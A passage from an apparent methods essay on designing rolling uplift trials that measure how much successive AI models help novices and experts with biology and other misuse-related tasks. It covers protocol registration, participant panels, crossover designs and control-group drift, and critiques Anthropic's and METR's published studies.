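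Some trials leave the safeguards on to measure the uplift from the public product. These trials also need fixed safeguard settings, because otherwise a low result could mean either that the safeguards worked throughout or that the developer tightened them partway through.

### Admitting and retiring models

Every new arm takes participants from the others. With 160 people, a team can put 80 in one model arm and 80 in the control group. If it adds a second model and divides people equally, each group has about 53, and the margin of error on each comparison grows by about 22%. The core therefore needs a limit on the number of arms and a rule for choosing among candidate models.

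A reasonable rule would admit a model if it clearly outscored every previously tested model on an automated test named in the core, or if it offered a relevant new tool. The developer would also have to guarantee the snapshot, and the panel would need enough free participants for the new arm and its controls. The core should also specify who chooses between candidates whose scores are too close to separate. A cut-off date, perhaps a week before the round starts, would give the team time to check the settings.

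I-SPY 2's three reasons for closing an arm also apply to uplift trials, with thresholds the team sets along with its other stopping rules. A team also needs a rule for what happens if a developer withdraws or alters the model. A newer release is a poor reason to close an arm halfway, because the team may then have too few results to judge either model. Berry and his colleagues waited until all of an arm's patients had had surgery before disclosing that it had stopped enrolling. Evaluators could also delay disclosing an early closure, so that the news doesn't affect the people still working.

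| Event | Fixed-model arm | Best-available arm |
|---|---|---|
| A better model appears before the cut-off date | The team considers it for a new arm | The team adds it to the set |
| A better model appears during the round | It waits for the next round, or opens a separate arm with newly randomised people | Everyone in the arm gets it at the same session, and the team records the date |
| The developer changes the model | The team stops enrolling and follows the registered analysis rule | The trial continues, and the team records the date |
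| The developer withdraws the model | The arm closes | Participants use the remaining models |

People already in a fixed-model arm should never move to the new release. Their results would then belong to neither model.

### What to register before the models exist

A team can register almost everything in the core before anyone has built the models it will test. This includes the success thresholds, the grading instructions, the main comparison and its code, and the rules for admitting and retiring models. The team then registers a completed appendix for each arm before that arm's first participant starts, giving the number of participants, the dates and the smallest effect the arm is likely to detect.

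Active Site registered its detailed statistical plan after the sessions had begun, while the investigators still didn't know who was in which arm. That works for a single trial, but in a rolling trial the team will know the results of earlier rounds when it writes later appendices, so it has to complete the statistical plan before the first round.

Active Site also preregistered the times at which it would draw random numbers from a public source run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and used those numbers to make the assignments. A rolling trial could register a new time for each arm so that outsiders could check that nobody had picked a convenient allocation.

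If a developer does not want to reveal an unreleased model, the team could deposit the appendix with an independent body, which would publish it when the model came out. *INCEPT*, which describes an intensive-care platform, says its organisers will publish every approved version of the core protocol and appendices. This lets readers see what changed between versions. Evaluators could also publish every version, after removing anything hazardous.

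### Planned adaptations and amendments

A change is a planned adaptation if someone with the registered protocol and the relevant facts could have worked out what the team would do. If the team had to make a new judgement, the change is an amendment. Adding GPT-5 was a planned adaptation because Active Site had defined the arm to include each company's whole model family. The following changes were amendments.

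| Amendment | When Active Site made it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Added an easier pass mark for pipetting, so that more people could start the later tasks | Second day | Few people were passing |
| Cut the amount of DNA needed for the cloning milestone to a fifth | Before anyone submitted a sample | The equipment could not produce the original amount |
| Replaced the planned statistical test with one suited to small numbers | Before learning who was in which arm | Too few people had succeeded |
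| Cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth | After the sessions, before learning who was in which arm | Participants had received too little material to reach the original amount |

The last of these matters most because virus production was one of the three core tasks, so the change altered the meaning of the trial's endpoint after all the samples were in. The investigators didn't know which samples came from the AI arm, so they could not have used the change to favour it, and their reason was sensible. Still, the trial's main result depends on the lower threshold. A rehearsal with the supplies participants would receive might have exposed the problem.

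This kind of amendment would also make rounds of a rolling trial hard to compare. If the team lowered the threshold between two rounds, the later model could appear more helpful only because success had become easier. The team should keep the original measurements as well as the pass or fail marks, so that it can regrade earlier rounds. It should also give the core a new version number and report results under both thresholds.

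Blinding offers less protection after the first round, because the investigators then know which models did well on which tasks. So someone who has not seen the earlier results should decide on changes to the core protocol. Mossop and colleagues advise monitoring committees to depart from the written design only for a compelling and clearly documented reason, and evaluators could apply the same standard to amendments.

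### A specimen appendix

The following appendix is for an invented model, Marlow 3, from an invented developer, Example Labs. It assumes a computer-based planning task that takes each participant two days.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Appendix | Number 7, under core protocol version 2.0 |
| Question | How much does access to Marlow 3 improve novices' planning scores, compared with the internet alone? |
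| Snapshot | marlow-3-2026-12-14; Example Labs guarantees the model and its settings until 12 February 2027 |
| Safeguards | External filters off; the model's own training to refuse unchanged |
| Tools | Web search and image upload on; code execution off |
| System prompt | The developer's standard text, attached in full |
| Usage limits | 150 messages a day, in supervised sessions only |
| Training | Core course only |
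| Records | All messages, uploaded files and refusals |
| Participants | 64 with Marlow 3 and 64 concurrent controls, for 80% power to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations |
| Dates | Cut-off 4 January 2027; sessions 11 January to 5 February 2027 |
| Weekly check | 140 fixed requests every Monday; investigate any significant rise in refusals |
| New release during the round | No change to this arm |
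| If the model or its settings change | Stop enrolling; analyse everyone, then separately analyse those in both arms who finished before the change |
| Departures from the core | None |

Suppose Example Labs releases Marlow 3.1 on 20 January. The team leaves the current arm unchanged and starts Appendix 8 for the next round, which may need only a new snapshot, new dates and a new check of the settings. On Monday 25 January the weekly check produces 22 refusals, up from seven at the start. Example Labs finds that it switched on a filter for all users by mistake on 22 January. The team stops enrolling and analyses the results as the current appendix requires. It has fewer participants than planned, but it doesn't have to invent a rule after seeing which arm is ahead.

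## Recruiting and keeping a standing panel

The specimen appendix allows one week between the cut-off date and the first session, which is too short to find 128 participants. The team therefore has to recruit and screen them beforehand and keep them willing to come at short notice. Experts and novices need different rules, because experts are scarce but can take part repeatedly, while novices no longer count as novices once they have done the task.

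No published misuse trial appears to have used a standing panel across several models. The rules below draw on recruitment in single uplift trials, medical trials in which patients try more than one treatment, and an experiment in which METR invited software developers back.

### Novices take part once

A participant who attended all 39 of Active Site's sessions spent 156 hours in the laboratory, or about four working weeks. That is twice the experience the trial's entry rule allowed, so nobody who finished could pass the same screening again. This includes the control group, who practised on the same tasks.

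Novices also gain experience from computer tasks, though more slowly. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the ten people without a science background had mostly studied subjects such as English, psychology and film. Each attempted about 39 biology problems. Because they alternated between AI and internet-only access, anything a person learned from AI on one problem could help with the next, which they had to attempt without it.

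A novice panel should therefore be a waiting list from which each person is called only once. Active Site advertised at Boston-area universities, on social media and recruitment platforms, and at community events. According to Hong and colleagues, it required people to be available for the whole study and excluded anyone who refused to be randomised. A rolling trial should ask about availability and willingness to be randomised at sign-up and again before each round. It should also recheck experience before each round, because someone on the list may have taken a laboratory course since signing up.

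The team also has to keep the mix of novices steady. Half of Active Site's participants came from biological fields, and 16% scored above 10 on a 30-point scale of biology experience, so they were a different kind of novice from Zhang's film and English graduates. If one round drew mainly on biology students and the next on humanities students, the measured uplift could change even if the models were equally helpful. A short reasoning test at sign-up would also help the team balance the arms, because among Active Site's internet-only participants, those with higher nonverbal reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture.

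### Experts can return

For experts, screening sets a minimum level of experience instead of a maximum. The team should record each person's degree, years of laboratory work, specialities and use of AI at work, because two people who qualify as experts may differ greatly.

Experts are also expensive. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. A biosecurity team could recruit graduate students instead of experienced virologists, but it would then measure uplift for a different group. Inviting the same few experts back is often a better compromise.

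### Pay and scheduling

Zhang and colleagues paid $28 an hour for written tasks and $50 for coding. Most of the people doing written tasks were hourly staff with no bonus for good answers, so the researchers thought they had little reason to cheat. Active Site paid by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol. Paskov and colleagues point out that performance rewards bring motivation closer to a real attacker's but tempt control participants to use AI secretly. Paying both arms the same hourly rate and completion bonus seems the safest default. A team that wants more determined participants could add a performance bonus if it supervises every session.

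Experts need dates in advance. A team might book them for four windows a year and pay them a small fee to keep those dates free, even if no model merits a trial. Novices need less notice, but the team must keep a list of more novices than each round requires. If half the people on the list can come in a given month, a round of 128 requires a list of about 256. Four such rounds a year would use up 512 first-time participants.

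Active Site let people choose morning or afternoon sessions and randomised them within each, which ensured enough space for both arms. A panel can do the same, and it should wait until people have arrived and completed the common training before telling them whether they will get AI, so that nobody stays home because they won't.

### Three ways to use a panel

A team can recruit new people each round, bring the same people back, or replace only some of them. Labour-force surveys use the third method, called partial rotation. The UK's Labour Force Survey, for example, interviews each household in five successive quarters and replaces a fifth of its households every quarter. An expert panel of 40 could follow the same pattern, with eight people joining and eight leaving each round.

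| Who takes part | Tasks | Main advantage | Main cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people each round, from a screened waiting list | Can stay the same | Nobody has practised | Many people to recruit, and more people who know the task after every round | Novices |
| The same people each round | Must be new | Few people needed | Practice and growing skill with AI | Experts, for a few rounds |
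| Partial rotation | Must be new to those returning | Newcomers show how much practice has changed the others | Continual recruitment and a more complex analysis | Experts, over a year or more |

The choice between new novices and returning experts affects how much time the reusable protocol saves. New novices can do the old task, so the team doesn't have to design or pilot another one. Returning experts need new tasks, which the team must write and pilot between rounds if it wants to start the trial soon after a model appears.

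### What a crossover saves

Returning participants are most useful when each person works both with and without the model, a design medical researchers call a crossover trial. In its simplest form, half the participants do one task with AI and then another with only the internet, and the other half do the reverse. In a parallel-group trial, such as Active Site's, each person belongs to only one arm.

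A crossover needs fewer people for two reasons. Each participant supplies two scores instead of one, which halves the number required. Comparing people with themselves also removes the lasting differences in ability between them, and this matters more when the two scores are closely related. Shi and Ye (2023), in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials*, derive the total for the same power:

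crossover total = parallel-group total × (1 − ρ) / 2

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores. If ρ is 0.6, the multiplier is 0.2, so the trial needs 20 people instead of 100. The formula assumes that scores vary equally with and without AI, that the uplift is the same in both periods, and that nothing from the first task affects the second.

The specimen trial of 128 people would need only 26 if it were run as a crossover with that correlation. Each person does two tasks, however, so the total work falls only to about 40% of the original. If each task takes 16 hours and experts earn $150 an hour, paying them would cost about $125,000 instead of $307,000. The participation stage also takes twice as long, which is tolerable for a two-day task but not for an eight-week one.

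Testing each person under both conditions could make small expert trials much more informative. Anthropic's virology trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations between Mythos Preview and the internet alone. If all 18 people in those two arms had done one task with Mythos Preview and one with the internet alone, the trial could have detected a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, assuming a correlation of 0.6 between each person's two scores and no carry-over between tasks.

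The team has to estimate ρ in a pilot, and small pilots give imprecise estimates. If a pilot of 20 people gives a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.82. The crossover might then need from 9 to 40 people for every 100 in a parallel-group trial, so it is prudent to plan with a value below the pilot's estimate.

### How carry-over distorts the result

Carry-over is anything a participant keeps from one task or round that changes their performance in the next. Suppose novices score 50 without AI, and AI adds ten points. Practice adds five points to everyone's score on the second task, whichever task came first. People who had AI on the first task also remember some of its explanations, which add four points when they do the second task without it.

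| Order | First task | Second task | Apparent gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, then internet only | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Internet only, then AI | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| Average | | | 8 |

The practice effect cancels out because it lowers the apparent gain by five points in one group and raises it by five in the other. The four remembered points do not cancel, so the measured uplift is eight points instead of ten. Practice effects cancel in a crossover trial only if people learn as much from working with AI as from working without it.

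Repeating the same task makes the problem worse. People who solved it with AI could reproduce the answer without AI, so the group that used AI first might show no gain from it, and the trial could miss about half the uplift. The trial could also exaggerate the uplift and raise a false alarm if people let the model do most of the work, because they may learn less than those who worked alone and do worse when the model is taken away.

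Drug trials often leave a gap between treatments, called a washout, so that the first drug can leave the body. Shi and Ye use the term "behavioral carry-over" for changes in habits that a washout is unlikely to remove. Their example is an HIV prevention trial in which 247 young women used a monthly vaginal ring for six months and a daily pill for another six, in random order. Some women who had got used to the ring, which needs little attention, might have found daily pills more of a burden. Consistent use was 7.6 percentage points higher with the ring in the first period and 8.4 points higher in the second, so any carry-over was probably too small to change the result much. Carry-over from learning is harder to dismiss in an uplift trial, because teaching is one of the main ways a model can help.

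The following table extends the calculation to cases where carry-over hides part of the uplift. It shows how many people a crossover trial needs to match the power of a parallel-group trial with 100 people.

| Correlation, ρ | No carry-over | Trial finds 75% of the true uplift | Trial finds 50% of the true uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 35 | 63 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 45 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 36 | 80 |
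| 0.8 | 10 | 18 | 40 |

A crossover can therefore remain more powerful than a parallel-group trial even when carry-over halves the measured uplift. But its estimate could then be precise but only half the real uplift, which is a problem if a developer's decision depends on the size of the effect.

*Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* recommends crossovers only for conditions that stay stable and treatments whose effects fade soon after patients stop them. Novices learning a technique meet neither requirement. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) gives vaccines as an example of a treatment unsuited to crossovers, because they change the patient permanently. A good explanation can also have a permanent effect on a novice. Experts have less to learn from any one task, so carryover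 should affect their results less.

### What task design can repair

The team needs pairs of tasks that require the same skills but have different answers. It should pilot both tasks on similar people and check that the scores and completion times are close. No pair will match perfectly, so the team should also randomise which task each person does with AI and which task comes first. If one task is slightly harder, it will then lower the scores with and without AI equally, on average.

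Randomisation can't stop participants from learning as they go, but the team can limit what they carry over by giving everyone practice with the tools beforehand, withholding scores and model answers until a participant leaves the panel, and never giving anyone the same task twice.

Li and colleagues warn that testing for carry-over and discarding the second task if the test is positive produces biased estimates. The test also has little power, so a negative result is only weak evidence that carry-over is absent. It is better to judge in advance whether carry-over is likely to be small, and to choose a parallel-group trial if it isn't. Carry-over within a round can't affect the first task, so the team can still publish the comparison from that task alone as a less precise supplement.

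Randomizing task order also can't separate the effect of practice from differences between successive models, because everyone on a returning panel uses the older model before the newer one exists. If scores with AI rise from one round to the next, the model may be better or the participants may be more practised. Each round therefore needs its own internet-only comparison, though this can't remove the effect of practice that helps people only when they use AI.

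### METR's attempt to invite people back

The most detailed evidence on repeated participation comes from software development. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. That August, it began a second experiment to test whether newer tools changed the result. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first study. The other 47 came from a more varied set of projects.

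The developers had a median of ten years' experience and chose tasks from their own projects. They described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. They recorded their time on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first study.

| Group | Estimated change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
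|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR judged the later data unreliable, mainly because of which developers had declined to take part and which tasks the others had left out. The estimates changed from a slowdown with AI to a speedup, and the speedup was larger for returning developers than for new ones. However, the intervals for both later estimates include zero, and the two groups worked on different kinds of projects.

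More developers than before were unwilling to do half their work without AI, even for pay. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment was therefore missing many of the people and tasks for which AI probably helped most, and the lower pay probably made this selection worse. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true speed-up and calls them very weak evidence about its size.

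Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran AI agents on one task while working on another, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. AI changed the kinds of task that some developers attempted and the quality of their work.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing tasks mattered. AI made developers about 6% faster across the whole sample. They were 12% faster on tasks where they had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% faster on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped these more, which gave a speed-up of roughly 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect, so the result shows how much selection might matter but does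 not correct for it.

METR is considering six alternatives. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay; give developers fixed tasks; or randomise whole developers instead of tasks. It could also rely more on observations of ordinary work, questionnaires, or tests of AI agents working alone. Randomising whole developers would stop people from choosing tasks based on whether they might have to do them without AI, but it would make them more reluctant to join and reduce statistical power. METR (2026) has since run a questionnaire about the speed and value that people gained from AI around March 2026. It considers surveys useful because they are cheap, but flawed because respondents struggle to answer complex numerical questions accurately.

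### Which of METR's problems affect misuse trials

A misuse trial avoids the most damaging problem, because the team chooses the tasks. Several of the others remain.

| Problem in METR's experiment | In a trial with assigned misuse tasks |
|---|---|
| Developers withheld tasks | Does not arise |
| AI changed which tasks they attempted | Does not arise |
| Keen AI users declined to take part | Can arise, especially among experts who use AI every day |
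| Lower pay affected who took part | Can arise whenever pay changes between rounds |
| Some people abandoned work without AI | Can arise, so the team should include everyone it randomised in the analysis |
| People worked on several things at once | Matters little if sessions are supervised and graders score the result |
| The quality of the work differed | Is part of what the trial measures |

Active Site's attendance figures suggest that novices will accept working without AI. The attendance requirement was met by 64 of the 77 people with AI and 64 of the 76 without it, and the two groups reported similar levels of frustration. But these novices had agreed to randomisation before they started, and going without AI didn't slow down their own jobs, so working biologists may be less willing to do it.

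A crossover design might attract people who would refuse to join a trial that could assign them to an internet-only arm. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson’s disease* observes that guaranteeing everyone the active treatment can help recruitment. METR's experience suggests that this has limits. Its developers could expect to use AI on about half their tasks, but many were still unwilling to work without it on the other half.

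Losing keen AI users matters more in a misuse trial, because the model may help them most. If they stay away, the trial could give false reassurance. The team should keep pay constant in real terms, ask everyone about their AI use before inviting them, and publish how those who accepted differed from those who declined.

### Participants' changing skill with AI

People get better at using AI both inside and outside the trial. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Repeated rounds give panel members some of that practice.

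Between the second and eighth weeks of Active Site's trial, people using AI came to think it had helped them less, despite their added practice, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped. A questionnaire about how useful people find AI is therefore a poor measure of how well they use it. A better measure would be a 20-minute exercise on an unrelated subject, in which participants must get a correct answer from a fixed model that sometimes makes mistakes.

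The practitioners suggested screening people for AI skill, giving them introductory training, balancing skill between the arms through randomisation, or adjusting for it in the analysis. A rolling trial could combine the last three. Screening out skilled users would be a mistake if real attackers are likely to have the same skills.

Partial rotation can also separate the effect of being on the panel from the general trend. Suppose newcomers score 50 on the exercise in January, and a different group of newcomers scores 56 in July. People who joined in January and stayed on the panel score 65 in July. Six points of their improvement probably reflect wider experience with AI, and the other nine reflect their time on the panel. The six points belong in an estimate of current risk because attackers are presumably learning too, while the other nine make the panel less like the people it is meant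 to represent.

### Dropouts and leaks

Dropouts do more damage in a crossover than in a parallel-group trial, because someone who does only one of the two tasks provides no within-person comparison. Li and colleagues examined 83 crossover trials of glaucoma treatments and found that 62 had missing data. In 52 of those, the researchers left the affected patients out. An uplift team should schedule the two tasks close together, pay most of the completion bonus after the second, and decide beforehand how to analyse missing scores.

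Losses also build up between rounds. If 85% of experts return each time, a panel of 40 has about 21 of its original members left by the fifth round. Those who stay may be unusually interested in AI or have unusually flexible jobs. Planned rotation replaces people before this happens, but the team should record those who left by choice separately from those who were rotated out.

Keeping tasks secret becomes harder as more people see them. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues agreed not to share the questions, and the researchers gave each question set a code name, but a few people found complete questions from two public sets online. The researchers stopped collecting data on one set early and asked participants not to look up answers to the other. A rolling trial should use unpublished tasks and search for them online before each round. Developers should also agree not to train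 models on the participants' conversations, since a later model might otherwise have been trained on the tasks it is tested with.

Panel members may also talk to one another. Practitioners suggested recruiting people from different places, staggering their sessions and offering an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing pay. For novices who all do the same task, the team could add one new task each round. If internet-only scores rise on the old task but not on the new one, the old task has probably leaked.

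### When to replace the panel

A panel has gone stale when its members no longer resemble the people they stand in for. The clearest sign is that, on the same new tasks, returning members do better than newcomers when neither group has AI, or gain more from using it. Other warning signs are falling completion times, similar answers from people who know each other, and a shrinking acceptance rate.

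A panel of 40 can detect only large differences in uplift between newcomers and returning members. Suppose that eight newcomers and 32 returning members each do one task with AI and one without, and that the two scores have a correlation of 0.6. One round then has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation. Pooling five rounds reduces the difference detectable at that rate to roughly 0.44 standard deviations. The team should therefore decide in advance how many rounds a member can serve, perhaps five, rather than wait for the difference to become statistically significant.

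Researchers running a standing panel should publish its make-up for every round. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a medical reporting standard for trials that randomise whole groups, recommends reporting whether successive periods involve the same people, different people or a mixture. For an uplift panel, that means separately reporting the results for newcomers and returning members, and giving the number of rounds each person has completed.

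## Choosing the control group for each new model

Every round needs a control group that works without the new model. Controls cost as much to recruit and pay as other participants, so a team that tests several models a year will want to use each control group more than once. This works well when the models are tested at the same time, but reusing a control group from months earlier is risky.

### Sharing one control group

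Suppose a team tests four models with 75 people each. Four separate trials, each with 75 controls, need 600 participants. If the models share one control group of 150, the team needs only 450. Each comparison also has twice as many controls, which reduces its standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance, by 13%. Four separate trials would need 800 people to match that precision.

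A short calculation gives the best size for the shared group. Let each of *k* model arms have *n* people and let the control group have *r* times as many, so that the total is *N* = *n*(*k* + *r*). If individual scores have variance σ² in every group, the variance of each estimated uplift is

σ²(1/*n* + 1/*rn*) = (σ²/*N*)(*k* + 1 + *r* + *k*/*r*)

For a fixed total, only *r* + *k*/*r* depends on *r*, and it is smallest when *r* = √*k*. The control group should therefore be about √*k* times as large as each model arm. The statistician Charles Dunnett recommended roughly this allocation in 1955 for comparing several treatments with one control.

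The next table shows how many people a team needs if every comparison is to be as precise as a two-arm trial with 75 people in each arm.

| Models tested together | People per model | Shared control | Total | Total with separate controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 64 | 91 | 219 | 300 |
| 3 | 59 | 103 | 280 | 450 |
| 4 | 57 | 110 | 338 | 600 |

The exact ratio of the control group to each model arm matters little. With four models and 450 people, five equal groups of 90 give standard errors for the comparisons with control that are only 5% larger than under the best split, and they make comparisons between models more precise. The best ratio also changes when the endpoint is success or failure, because outcomes vary less when success is rare. If 10% of controls and 25% of model users succeed, the best control group for four models is about 1.4 times the size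 of each model arm, instead of twice.

A statistical drawback of sharing a control group is that if the controls do badly by chance, all four models look more helpful than they are. With a control group twice the size of each model's arm, the errors in any two comparisons have a correlation of one third. Four alarms in the same round are therefore weaker evidence than four alarms from separate trials.

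### Why an old control misleads

New models rarely arrive together. If one appears in June, the January controls have already finished, and reusing their results would save half the cost of a two-arm trial. But the comparison then includes everything that has changed since January:

estimated uplift = true uplift + change in control performance

Suppose 10% of controls succeeded in January, and 16% would succeed in June because people have become more skilled or search engines have improved. In June, 21% of people with the new model succeed. The true uplift is five percentage points, but comparing them with the January controls gives 11.

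Drift can also lower the control success rate. If the graders have become stricter and only 6% of controls would now succeed, a model with the same five-point uplift raises its users' success rate to 11%. Comparing that with the January control gives an uplift of only one point, which is falsely reassuring. Upward drift seems more likely while people are still learning to use better tools, so old controls will probably exaggerate uplift more often than they understate it.

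If control performance has risen since the old controls were tested, recruiting more people makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose it has risen from 10% to 16% and the new model gives no uplift. A trial that compares 150 people with 150 old controls at a one-sided threshold of 0.05 raises a false alarm about 46% of the time. With 600 people in each group, the rate is about 93%, because the larger trial measures the drift more precisely.

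### Correcting for drift

The safest remedy is to use only concurrent controls, meaning participants randomised in the same period as the model arm. Drift then affects both groups, so the team can compare them without assuming anything about its size. But the team needs a new control group in every round.

A second remedy is a regression that includes the round as well as the arm. It estimates how much scores changed between rounds, adds that change to the old controls' results, and combines them with the new controls' results. This helps only if another arm also appears in both rounds. Otherwise, the regression estimates the change from the controls alone, so the adjusted old results have the same average as the new ones and add nothing.

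A team can repeat an older model in the new round as a bridging arm, which links the round to an earlier one. This arm can also replace a new control group. To estimate the new model's uplift, the team measures how much more it helps participants than the old model does, then adds the old model's uplift from the earlier round. This assumes that the old model's uplift hasn't changed.

To see how these assumptions affect the estimates, suppose the January round also tested an older model, A, and 16% of the people using it succeeded. The June round tests the new model, B, with the results given above, and every group in both rounds has the same number of people. B's true uplift is five points. The table shows what each method would estimate for B in two cases. In the first, everyone has improved by six points since January. In the second, only the controls have improved, because their ordinary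 tools have caught up with model A.

| Comparison for model B | Standard error (new control = 1) | Estimate if everyone improved | Estimate if only controls improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New control only | 1.00 | 5 | 5 |
| Old control only | 1.00 | 11 | 11 |
| Old and new controls pooled | 0.87 | 8 | 8 |
| Both controls, adjusted by regression | 0.94 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Old control, linked through model A | 1.41 | 5 | 11 |

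In simulations published in 2022, the statistician Marta Bofill Roig and colleagues reached the same conclusion about regression for medical trials. They simulated a platform trial that added a second treatment partway through. Adjusting for time period increased power and kept false positives at the intended rate, provided that the trend over time was the same in every arm and additive on the scale of the model. When the arms had different trends, false positives could exceed that rate.

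Equal trends across arms are harder to assume in an uplift trial than in many drug trials. Better search tools help people who have nothing else, but add little for someone who already has a strong chatbot. Growing skill with AI helps the model arms but not the controls. Additivity can also fail, because a change that lifts success from 10% to 16% in one group may have a different effect on a group that starts at 50%.

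A bridging arm is also an inefficient way to improve precision. Giving 75 more people model A in June would reduce the standard error for model B by about 6%. Dividing the same 75 people between model B and the new control would reduce it by 18%. The reason to repeat an old model is to learn whether the new one is better and whether the old one's uplift has shrunk.

A rolling trial should base its main result on concurrent controls and use the adjusted old controls only in a secondary analysis. The team can also remove drift in grading with little extra work by mixing some stored reports from the last round in with the new ones graders receive. If the old reports get lower marks than before, the graders have become stricter.

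### Anthropic's virology trials

Anthropic's tests of the Claude models show how these problems arise in practice. The virology trial of Mythos Preview was one of a series in which biologists wrote protocols with the help of successive models. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The figures below come from the system cards Anthropic published in February and April 2026.

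| Model | Days allowed | People with the model | Internet-only control | Mean critical failures with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 | Not given | Not given | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 5.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 3 | 12 | The same 6 | 4.3 |

Differences in the deadline could explain the first three results even if the models were equally helpful. A straight line with 1.4 fewer failures for each extra day passes within half a failure of all three. Opus 4.6 therefore may not have been less helpful than the model it replaced, although its result was worse. Anthropic warns that the different conditions may account for some of the differences. The effect of an extra day is uncertain, because the participants testing Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had the same 16 working hours. Those on the longer schedule may have had more time to rest and think, or may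 have done some unrecorded work.

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had the same schedule, so they give the best comparison between models in the series. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 2.3 fewer failures than those with Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't report how widely individual results varied. If the standard deviation was two failures, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 to 4.1. If it was three, the interval includes zero.

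The February and April cards give the same average for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic probably reused that group's results instead of running it again. It may have reused the control group too, though this isn't clear from either card. A gap of a few weeks or months leaves little time for drift. But reuse would mean that participants were not randomly assigned to Mythos Preview or the control group, and with groups this small, a few unusually able recruits could change the result.

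The evidence is stronger that Mythos Preview helps more than the internet alone. Anthropic reports a significant difference, although the card's text doesn't give the control group's average. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's risk evaluations, the control group scored 0.27 on the full marking scheme, where a perfect protocol scores 1. Participants with Opus 4.6 had scored 0.52. Even with only six controls, a gap of that size suggests a substantial uplift in planning.

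Comparing the uplift from Opus 4.5 with the uplift from Mythos Preview is much harder. Each model's group had a control group with the same deadline, so subtracting the control group's average should remove the effect of the extra day, as long as that day helped everyone equally. But the comparison then includes chance errors from four small groups, so it would have 80% power only if the two uplifts differed by about 1.9 standard deviations.

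The control group was also too small for the number of models compared with it. By the √*k* rule, two arms of about 11 people need a control group of about 16. With ten more controls, the trial could have reliably detected a difference between Mythos Preview and the internet as small as about 1.1 standard deviations, rather than 1.4.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols without a human participant. These averaged 4.0 failures, slightly fewer than the protocols written by people using the model. Runs like these can't replace a human control group, but a team can repeat them at any time with every model it still has. If the task and grading stay the same, the team can use them to compare models without the results depending on who volunteered.

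### Trials without a control group

Anthropic's later cards rely less on control groups. In February 2026, the company reported a second trial, in which 20 molecular biologists proposed new biological workflows with or without AI. Those with AI scored about twice as high as those without, and scores did not differ significantly between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In April, a related trial of threat planning had ten participants, all of whom had Mythos Preview. Graders judged the results to be similar to those from earlier models.

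When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, its list of evaluations no longer included the virology protocol trial. One trial still had a control group, with three chemists using only the internet while seven others worked with the model, and Anthropic reports a significant uplift. In another exercise, six pairs, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using AI, planned a defence against a crop disease. The pairs took 16 hours to produce plans that independent experts estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average.

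Those biologists worked in three teams of generalists and three teams that included specialist knowledge of plant disease. Two of the generalist teams beat every specialist team, and Anthropic suggests that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result fits that explanation, but nobody measured how large the advantage was without the model. If both kinds of team were equally good, generalist teams would still take the top two places by chance one time in five.

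In September, Anthropic reported no internet-only group in its human tests of Mythos 5.1. It again compared specialists with generalists, all of whom had the model, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November card, quotes similar results for Mythos 5.2. In two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders thought the work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

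Anthropic made this change because its more recent evaluations test whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, which a control group with only the internet can't show. Comparing generalists who have the model with specialists who don't would show it, but in these exercises the specialists had the model too.

Expert estimates are a weak substitute for a control group. Forecasters greatly overestimated how well both of Active Site's groups would do. The participants in Anthropic's exercises had at least done the task, but only with AI, so they had to imagine doing it without AI. The estimates also can't be compared over time, because the task changed between the June estimate of 72.5 days and the November estimate of 15.

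A real control group would be cheap by comparison. Six more biologists working 16 hours each at $150 an hour would cost $14,400. If the model compresses months of work into two days, the difference should be obvious even with only six people in the control group.

### What the control group may use

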